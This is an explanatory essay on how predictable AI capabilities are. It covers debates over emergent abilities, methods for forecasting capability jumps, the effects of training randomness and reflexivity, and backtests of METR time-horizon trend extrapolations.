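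"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give credit only for an exact match or only for ranking the right option first. These are also two of the most common ways to score a language test, which weakens the figure as evidence that the scoring created the jumps. A more direct check used the LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous measure. The researchers also deliberately created jumps in image-recognition networks. These networks improved smoothly on single images but seemed to gain a sudden ability when the test required several right answers in a row.

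The paper does not deny that real emergence may occur. It concludes that some of the claimed cases came from the analysis.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise. They thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing.

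### Whether the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One objection is that the all-or-nothing score may be the important one. If a cyberattack needs ten steps, an attacker who fails at the ninth may do little damage. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that in many policy settings the measure people care about may really be discontinuous. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) objects that a smooth substitute does not explain why the score of interest rises suddenly.

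This objection concerns what to forecast, and a smooth score may still be the best way to forecast it. A tester who measures the ten steps separately and finds a success rate of 0.8 at each can predict a rate of 0.11 for the whole task, and can see that improving each step to 0.95 would raise it to 0.60. The success rate of a single attempt may also be the wrong measure of danger. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, an attacker who can easily make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, long before an ordinary test shows a jump.

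A more serious difficulty is finding the smooth score in time to forecast with it. Evaluators can easily mark each digit of a sum separately, but for a task that no AI system has completed, they may have to guess which steps matter, and they may learn which ones to measure only after a stronger model has succeeded.

The steps can also affect each other. Suppose a model succeeds at each of ten steps with probability 0.8, and a later model learns to notice each failure and retry the step once. The probability of success at each step rises to 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and the probability of completing the whole task rises from 0.11 to 0.66. A test that allowed only one attempt at each step would have shown no improvement.

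*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under one score and gradually under another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. For a forecaster, whether the ability is called emergent matters less than whether the gradual score can be used to predict the jump in the other score.

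### Jumps that remain under smooth scores

Some jumps in performance remain when researchers change how they score the tests. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then compared test scores with loss instead of model size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the size of the model.

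On the two exam tests, the probability that the models assigned to the right answer also began to rise only at about that loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that it was still no better than a guesser's. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. A model that puts 70 percent on a random option and 10 percent on each of the others scores 1.02 on average. The early improvement therefore need not support the sceptics, because a model can go from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without knowing more about the answers.

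Du and colleagues therefore propose a different definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports their approach. It tested whether models could recall and continue sequences they had seen earlier, and these abilities appeared at nearly the same loss in models of different sizes, with a slight exception for the smallest.

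A loss threshold makes a jump easier to forecast, because scaling laws predict loss well. But it is little help to the first developer who approaches it. Nobody could know that 2.2 was the threshold until some model had a loss below 2.2 and scored above chance. The 2.2 figure also does not carry over directly to models trained on different text.

Other researchers have looked inside the networks for the cause of jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve, and argues that emergence is therefore "not a mirage". But such a jump can be predictable, since someone who understands the problem well enough can work out the required number of layers in advance.

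*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden abilities to attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a network uses at each point. When the researchers copied a learned pattern into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared sooner. The jump therefore reflected a real change in the network, and the researchers had identified what the network lacked before it.

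### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Even a smooth score can be hard to extrapolate, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. For every question, they measured how closely the result correlated with training compute at each stage of turning a model's raw probabilities into a score.

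They illustrate the results with ARC Challenge, a test of school science. For about 90 percent of its questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When the researchers counted only the listed answer options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40 percent. Converting the probabilities to Brier scores made little difference, but marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

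The rescaled probability is harder to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong option 1 percent, with most of the rest on words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 10 and 15 percent. The right answer's probability has risen fivefold, but the model now chooses the wrong option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that in real models the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of a wrong one can vary by several orders of magnitude. The effects of this variation do not cancel out when researchers average over many questions.

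This result weakens one part of the 2023 argument. The Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, but it did not restore the close relation with compute. Forecasters might do better by predicting the probability a model gives to each wrong option on every question, although the researchers leave open whether such predictions would be accurate. The problem is limited to tests with listed options, so it is little evidence about tasks such as breaking into a network.

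### Detecting very low success rates

If small models do succeed occasionally, testers can see a jump coming by letting them try many more times. In PassUntil, a method from Hu, Liu and colleagues, the tester draws answers from the model and checks each one until one or two are correct, up to a limit of as many as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Easy questions need only a few attempts, which leaves more computing time for the hard ones.

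The forecast relies on the same reasoning as the argument about scores. If the loss on every token of the answer falls as a power of model size N, the probability of a fully correct answer is about

P = e^(−c × N^(−a))

where c and a are constants. The logarithm of (−log P) then falls along a straight line as log N grows, and researchers can extend the line to larger models. Hu, Liu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion, which took about 2.5 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. They tried fitting one line to the whole test and a separate line to each question.

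| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one line | Forecast from separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (models trained on code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming (models trained on code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Separate lines worked better on three of the four tasks, but they overestimated the success rate on the film task by 19 percent. All of the actual rates were below 6 percent, so these forecasts covered only the start of the rise. The method also needs tasks on which guessing almost never works. On a test with four options, a model gets 25 percent right by luck, which hides small improvements. Making 100,000 attempts is affordable for a short program but would be very expensive for an attack that takes hours.

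Hu, Liu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow the formula. They gave the models eight tasks with unusual patterns, such as rewriting dates in a strange format. On five, the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts, so there was too little data to tell whether the same happened. The researchers fitted curves to the results on the five accelerated tasks afterwards but did not predict those results.

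Multiplying the chances of several steps cannot explain this acceleration. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula at its own rate, the success rate on the whole task will either follow the formula or rise more slowly than it predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits progress. They suggest instead that a model can contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows.

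An invented example shows why that would be difficult to forecast. Let N be model size relative to the smallest model. Mechanism A succeeds with probability e^(−5 × N^(−0.2)) and mechanism B with probability e^(−50 × N^(−0.7)), and the network uses whichever is better. A is better up to N = 100, so models up to that size follow A's curve exactly. Extending that curve to N = 1,000 predicts a success rate of 28 percent, but the actual rate is 67 percent because the network uses B at that size. Whether real networks work this way is uncertain, since Hu, Liu and colleagues showed only that a curve with two mechanisms fits their data better.

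### Revealing an ability by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues' method can work even when the small models do no better than chance. Researchers usually test a model by putting a few examples in the prompt. Snell and colleagues also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. The ability then appears in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples bring it out in weaker models still. They repeat this with different numbers of examples and fit the curve

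E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, a and C are constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a future model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of training, then checked its forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. They then left out the most advanced of the small models to see how far ahead the method could forecast. It could predict results for models trained with 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

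If training compute grows fivefold a year, those leads correspond to 5 to 11 months. If better algorithms add a sixfold yearly gain, they shrink to 2 to 5 months.

 

An error of 0.1 in loss is a sizable fraction of these leads. Snell and colleagues also predicted how large Meta's LLaMA 2 models would have to be to begin solving a difficult set of programming problems. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of them. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 lower, or about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that scale, an error of 0.1 in loss changes the predicted model size by a factor of two to three. Nobody can check the forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model is that large.

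Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning has this effect, and they warn that the method may work less well for agents that must combine many skills. To forecast a dangerous capability this way, a developer would also need examples of the dangerous task, which may be risky to collect. A positive result would also be evidence of a present risk, because if a few hundred examples are enough to give a small model the ability, anyone with similar examples and access to the model's parameters could do the same today.

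Researchers who know how an ability develops inside a network can watch for its early signs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this in 30 small language models by tracking an internal component that forms before the models learn to continue repeated patterns. The component gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the run. In an artificial language designed to mislead the method, the component also formed in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Howe eliminated these false alarms with a rule that used more knowledge of the mechanism, but for most dangerous capabilities nobody knows what the early signs are.

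### Practical or intrinsic limits

Most of this dispute concerns the practical limit. All-or-nothing scores and small tests hide progress that better measurements can reveal. Jumps that remain under smooth scores can still be predictable. Performance on MMLU and GSM8K stayed at chance level until models reached the loss threshold that Du and colleagues identified, yet fine-tuning gave its longest lead on these two tests. That lead is still far shorter than the thousandfold range of compute covered by OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming performance, which left out the hardest exercises.

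A jump would be evidence of an intrinsic limit only if even nearly perfect measurements of smaller models could not be used to predict whether or when the ability would appear. Accelerated emergence may be such a case, because the scores of small models may not reveal a second mechanism. In the invented example, however, mechanism B already succeeds about five times in 100,000 attempts at N = 10, so a tester who could recognise its solutions might detect it long before it became dominant.

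Random variation in training is a stronger candidate explanation for emergent capabilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that training runs differing only in random seed can split into clear successes and failures, even when performance is scored on a smooth metric.

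## Whether AI capabilities have an intrinsic limit of predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that some events look unpredictable only until a new method or more effort uncovers a pattern. It therefore defines unpredictability relative to a set of methods:

unpredictability = the lowest value of E[S(f, v)] for any f in F_b

Here v is the outcome at a time h after the forecast, f is a forecasting method, S is a score such as the Brier score, and E is the average over possible outcomes. F_b is the set of methods available to a forecaster with a budget b of computing power, data and time. A developer may therefore be able to predict an event that an outsider cannot, and an event that is unpredictable two years ahead may be predictable two weeks ahead. A practical limit comes from today's methods and budgets, whereas an intrinsic limit would remain however large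 b became.

Three things might set an intrinsic limit on how predictable AI capabilities are: chance in training, discoveries nobody has made yet, and the influence of forecasts on what happens.

### Chance in training

A random seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training text. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they rarely see how much the seed matters.

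In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds per network size, then tested them on 40-digit problems. Networks with a single layer always failed the test. From three layers upward, networks of the same size split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the seed.

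They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a language model, at 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they did not learn to answer in the required form. With 10 percent, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all 80 runs scored at about the guessing level or above. For a model three times as large, 10 percent was enough for all runs to do so. The two groups therefore differed in a modest ability, mostly that of answering in the right format. The training loss of the 80 runs showed no such split, so a scaling law for loss would not have revealed it.

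*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines when an ability appears during training. It uses Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to finish repeating a string of characters. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different steps for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. The researchers suggest that each extra attention head gives a model another chance to learn the pattern it needs. The tasks are elementary, and the researchers do not know whether the result holds for models above a billion parameters.

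### What chance does to a forecast

Suppose that 30 percent of seeds produce a model with a certain ability. Before training, the best possible forecast for one run is 0.3, and its expected Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the same figure for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The base rate for runs of this kind is also 0.3, so the forecast does no better than predicting the base rate.

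Forecasters can achieve more skill when the runs differ in size. Suppose half of the runs are small and succeed 10 percent of the time, and half are large and succeed 90 percent of the time. Forecasting the overall base rate of 0.5 for every run gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who knows the sizes scores 0.09, for a skill of 0.64. Chance reduces accuracy most at sizes where success is neither rare nor nearly certain.

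A government may also care more about whether any developer will get the ability than about whether one particular run will produce it. In the table, each run is assumed to succeed with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected Brier score of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
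| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With ten runs, chance hardly affects the forecast, but it is difficult to establish that the probability is 0.3. An estimate from 80 seeds has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and an estimate from ten seeds has a standard error of 14 points, but the developer of a leading model usually trains it only once.

The 0.21 is also not an absolute minimum. If a developer fixes the seed and removes every other source of randomness, the result of training is already determined, and a forecaster with enough computing power could predict it perfectly by training the same model with the same seed. But that would create the dangerous model before the warning, so chance effectively sets an intrinsic limit on forecasts issued before training.

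### Averages and single abilities

Other studies of seeds have found much less variation, mainly because they look at averages. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of Pythia models and found that models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy whatever the seed, except for two runs with 410 million parameters whose loss had spiked during training. But models with different seeds often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

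The evidence from larger models is mixed:

- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. On a grammar test alone, the spread was 1.6 points.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy among eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They remained large when only the starting parameters varied and the data stayed in the same order.
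- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models at programming. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the score was half a point or less with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1 point with 7 billion.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters and found that changing the seed mattered more than any change to the data or the training recipe. That model activates only some of its parameters for each token, which may have amplified the differences.

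Size alone therefore does not remove the effect of the seed. The seed will add little error to a forecast of average performance across many tests, but it may add a lot to a forecast of whether a particular dangerous capability will appear. None of these studies tested a dangerous capability, so they cannot show how often one would depend on chance in a leading model.

### Forecasting a single run from its early signs

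Once training begins, a forecaster can look for signs of how a particular run will turn out. Howe's study of early signs used 30 small models with identical settings and different seeds. Each was a two-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They learned an artificial language with repeated passages, and the ability to continue a repeated passage appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. A forecast based on the settings alone would have predicted the same step for all 30 runs.

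Howe tracked an attention head that picks out the preceding token and recorded when it reached a fixed strength in each run. The runs reached that strength in almost the same order as they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be identical order). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, compared with 975 for the attention head, so the loss rule mostly detected a change already under way.

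Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within it in all of the other 15. Since the dates of appearance across all 30 runs spanned 1,750 steps, the component removed most of the uncertainty that the seed had created.

For a harder test, Howe fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new kinds of runs. The interval was right in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in nine of ten runs with a new artificial language. The rule failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, because the notice became 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the component appeared after a median of 84 percent of the time it took to gain the ability. Howe fixed a new interval in advance based on this proportion, and it was right in all five runs with another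 learning rate.

Howe also created runs in which the ability could not develop, either by removing the repetition from the text or by using a network with only one layer. The component never set off an alarm in these runs. The ten false alarms in Howe's misleading language occurred because the component formed there even without repetition, since the preceding token still helps prediction. The stricter rule eliminated these false alarms by requiring the component and an early improvement in behaviour at the same time. It gave a median notice of 1,900 steps in the runs that gained the ability.

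These results show that a seed's effect can be unpredictable before training and predictable partway through. They are weak evidence about frontier models, the most advanced models of the leading developers. Howe studied one simple ability in networks small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card, and researchers already knew which component came first. They don't know this for most dangerous capabilities. A developer that trains one large model also can't estimate the false-alarm rate, because it has no set of runs without the ability.

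Changes in training methods are another problem. In an earlier part of the study, which used 466 runs on simpler tasks, the monitor that best avoided false alarms lost the most warning time when the training method changed.

There would also be little warning. If the 84 percent held in a large run and an ability appeared on day 60, the alarm would come on day 50 or 51. Nine or ten days may not be enough for even one METR evaluation.

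### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Forecasts over several years also depend on training methods that do not exist yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this kind of uncertainty is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* presents an argument that runs as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.
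3. Therefore, no society can scientifically predict the future course of its history.

The first premise applies well to AI, where much of the progress comes from better algorithms.

Popper supports the second premise by arguing that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Anyone who could describe next year's best training method in full would already have discovered it. This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can still predict that someone will probably solve a problem by a certain date. Some of the uncertainty is also only practical, since a developer may know of a new method months before anyone outside the company does.

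A forecaster may be able to estimate the combined effect of next year's discoveries without knowing any of them, just as an insurer can estimate next year's claims without knowing which houses will burn down. The METR time horizon grew fairly steadily from 2019 to 2025, although nobody in 2019 could have described the training methods of 2025.

How far ahead AI capabilities can be forecast depends on whether progress comes from many small discoveries or a few large ones. Suppose that discoveries arrive randomly and independently, and add an average of three doublings a year to a capability measure. If there are about 30 discoveries a year, each worth a tenth of a doubling, the standard deviation of a year's growth is 0.1 × √30, or 0.55 doublings. If there are about three a year, each worth a whole doubling, the standard deviation is √3, or 1.7 doublings. A forecaster who knows the average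 exactly and accepts a standard error of one doubling can forecast 40 months ahead in the first case, but only 4 months ahead in the second.

Real progress seems to include both large and small discoveries. The arrival of reasoning models, which misled the pairwise judges, was a large one. Discoveries are also not independent, because some make others possible, so the real limit may be shorter than calculated here.

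Popper argued that a trend by itself cannot justify a prediction, even of totals, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, unlike a scientific law, which holds everywhere. The apparent speed-up in METR time horizons fits this warning. But Popper accepted that observing trends can be useful, and he was arguing against people who claim to know where history must go, which is a much stronger claim than a forecaster makes by giving a wide probability distribution.

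Even a probability forecast assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, as an article in Scientific American points out. A coin can only land heads or tails, but the article argues that nobody can list everything an economy might produce. Forecasters of AI can list the dates on which METR might first report a time horizon of 100 hours, but not the dangerous capabilities that nobody has thought of. They can set aside some probability for "something else", but a developer cannot build a specific safeguard against it.

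### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about AI, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict, because the people who build, fund and regulate AI respond to them. This effect is called reflexivity. A forecast of fast progress may attract investment that makes progress faster, while a forecast of danger may lead to delays, safeguards or laws that prevent the harm. The definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* does not cover reflexivity, because its formula assumes that issuing a forecast does not change the probability of each outcome.

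In some cases, reflexivity makes a correct public forecast impossible. Suppose a government will restrict AI training if its official forecasters announce a chance of 50 percent or more that a dangerous capability will appear within a year. The chance is 80 percent without the restriction and 10 percent with it. Any forecast of 50 percent or more triggers the restriction and lowers the chance to 10 percent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 80 percent, so no number the forecasters announce can be correct.

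The problem disappears if the government responds gradually. Suppose a published forecast of q leads to precautions that change the true chance to 0.8 − 0.7q. A forecast of 0.47 is then correct, because 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.47 ≈ 0.47. A correct forecast exists whenever the true chance changes smoothly with the published forecast, but to find it, forecasters must predict the government's response as well as the technology.

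Forecasters can also avoid the problem by giving two numbers, 80 percent without the restriction and 10 percent with it. Popper considered such conditional predictions typical of natural science, and climate scientists likewise make separate projections for different levels of emissions. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can score the other forecast.

Reflexivity also distorts the record of past forecasts. If the forecasters announce an 80 percent chance of the capability and the resulting restriction prevents it, their Brier score is 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for saying 50 percent, even though the warning led to the outcome the government wanted. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. The effect is probably larger at long lead times, since investors and legislators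 need time to respond.

### Comparison with Lorenz's limit

Lorenz's limit comes from errors that spread from small motions of the air to larger ones. Undiscovered methods and reflexivity are more like the uncertainty about future emissions in a climate projection, since neither involves errors spreading in this way.

Chance in training is a closer match. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested the comparison directly in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied an image-recognition network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions.

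After that, the resemblance to weather weakens. The distance between the networks did not grow exponentially. Sensitivity also faded quickly during training, whereas the atmosphere always remains sensitive to small changes. The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of the training, and halfway through, only very large changes still mattered. Language models were a partial exception, since longer pretraining sometimes made them more sensitive during fine-tuning. The experiment also compared networks with similar accuracy, so it shows that tiny changes affect how a network solves a task, but not whether they affect how well it does so.

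Language models trained from different random seeds can drift apart and then become more alike again, unlike weather forecasts that have completely diverged. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of Pythia models, with five seeds for each model size. The predictions diverged between about training steps 256 and 2,000, then slowly converged. They converged faster in larger models and hardly at all in the smallest, but predictions of rare words ended further apart than they began.

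For Lorenz's argument to apply to AI, a small difference in one training run would have to spread to the model's overall ability and then to the progress of the whole industry. The studies of random seeds suggest that it doesn't, since individual abilities vary from seed to seed while averages mostly stay the same. Automated AI research might change this, because a run that happened to produce a better AI researcher could speed up every later run, but nobody has demonstrated such an effect.

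No one can test for a limit of predictability the way meteorologists do, because there are no agreed equations for AI progress. Scaling laws do not describe when researchers will find new methods or how much investors will spend. Researchers also cannot rerun the AI industry's history from 2019, although they can rerun the training of a small model hundreds of times.

Another obstacle is that there are too few cases. Popper held that long-term prophecies are possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses. The atmosphere is recurrent enough that Buizza and Leutbecher could measure a skill horizon. A dangerous capability arrives for the first time only once, and a single outcome cannot show at what lead time forecasts of it lose their skill.

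## Extrapolating capability trends over months and years

Unlike the first arrival of a dangerous capability, general progress is something that researchers measure again and again, so they can check forecasts of it against many outcomes. The usual method is to plot each leading model's score against its release date, fit a line and extend it. For the METR time horizon h, which has grown exponentially, the line is

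log2 h = c + t/T

where t is the date in months, T is the doubling time and c is the starting level.

The release date stands in for everything that improves over time, such as compute and algorithms, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how much compute a secretive company used. But this assumes that all these things will go on improving together at the same rate.

### Backtests on test scores

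In a backtest, a forecaster uses only data from before a past date to predict what came after, then compares the prediction with what happened. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models and six tests in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

Two of the methods predicted a test score directly, one from training compute and the other from release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a test score with an S-shaped curve. One general measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many tests. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each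 time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| General measure used on the way | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

With the direct line from date to score as the reference forecast, the best method has a skill score of about 0.57, and the method that goes from compute to Elo rating has a skill score of about −1.5. These figures are noisy because each test group contains only a few leading models. They also pool all the test groups, so they don't show how the error grew with lead time.

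Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, for January 2026. They expected models to score 54 percent in a simple setup and 87 percent in the best publicly known setups. Most of the gap comes from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems in the researchers' own setup and 62 percent in the best public one. Anyone who extends a trend in test scores has to say which kind of setup the forecast assumes, because a 30-point difference is larger than most of the backtest errors.

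### A capability index

Single tests make poor trend lines because models saturate them within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by linking 38 tests into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect them.

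On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The scale tracks METR time horizons fairly well, and a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons growing about 7.6-fold a year, or doubling every four months. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval spans 3.5 doublings even though the forecast assumes the trend itself will not change.

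The researchers also tested a forecast made as if in September 2024, and it would have been slightly too low over the following year. They deliberately chose the least favourable date. The first reasoning models came out just afterwards, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. They show the error on a graph but don't give its size at each lead time.

When the researchers let the slope of the capability trend change once, the best fit had capability rising by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the earlier slope for a year past the change would have underestimated capability by 0.34 units, which is about six months of progress at the new pace, or 1.8 doublings of the METR time horizon.

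### Forecasts of the METR time horizon

The METR time horizon has the best public record of forecasts and outcomes. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months. Their 80 percent interval for when AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month was about two years wide. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 6.5 doublings above a time horizon of 110 minutes, roughly the level of the best models in mid-2025. Those doublings would take 46 months at seven months each, or 26 months at four months each. One plausible change in the growth rate therefore moves the date by 20 months, nearly the width of the interval.

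Some forecasts from that period were too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, includes a curve for the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read the curve as reaching 4 hours by the end of that year. METR's best estimate for a model released by then was 55 minutes, so the curve was 2.1 doublings too high after about nine months. According to another commenter, the scenario also required a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best model scored about 75 percent.

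ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled having found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, the best model that METR had measured by then, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, or 1.8 doublings less. The post put the doubling time at about 135 days during 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

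In January 2026 METR revised its task set, and its estimates of growth went up. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal reported the same figure from METR's November 2026 update, so the slowdown had not come by then.

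### How large the errors were

Faisal also reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, we can score the forecasts that someone could have made in August 2025. These forecasts start from GPT-5 and use either the historical doubling time of 210 days or the more recent one of 135 days.

| Lead time | Best measured model | METR time horizon | Actual growth (doublings) | Shortfall of 210-day trend | Shortfall of 135-day trend |
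|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 months | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 15.5 months | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The 210-day trend would have put a 40-hour time horizon in about December 2027, 13 months late, and the 135-day trend would have been about three months late. If the 210-day trend is the reference forecast, the 135-day trend has a skill of 0.88 at the longest lead time.

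The three results overlap and share one starting point, and the measurements are poor. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the slower trend's shortfall at six months could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 doublings. The last row depends on a rounded figure from a new set of tasks. The fall in the last column from 1.0 to 0.6 is probably noise and doesn't show that the forecast improved with lead time.

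Extrapolating the recent trend was more accurate than extrapolating the long one partly by luck, because growth happened to stay fast. If growth had returned to its earlier pace, as forecast in the commentary on METR's revision, the forecaster who used only a few recent models would have done worse.

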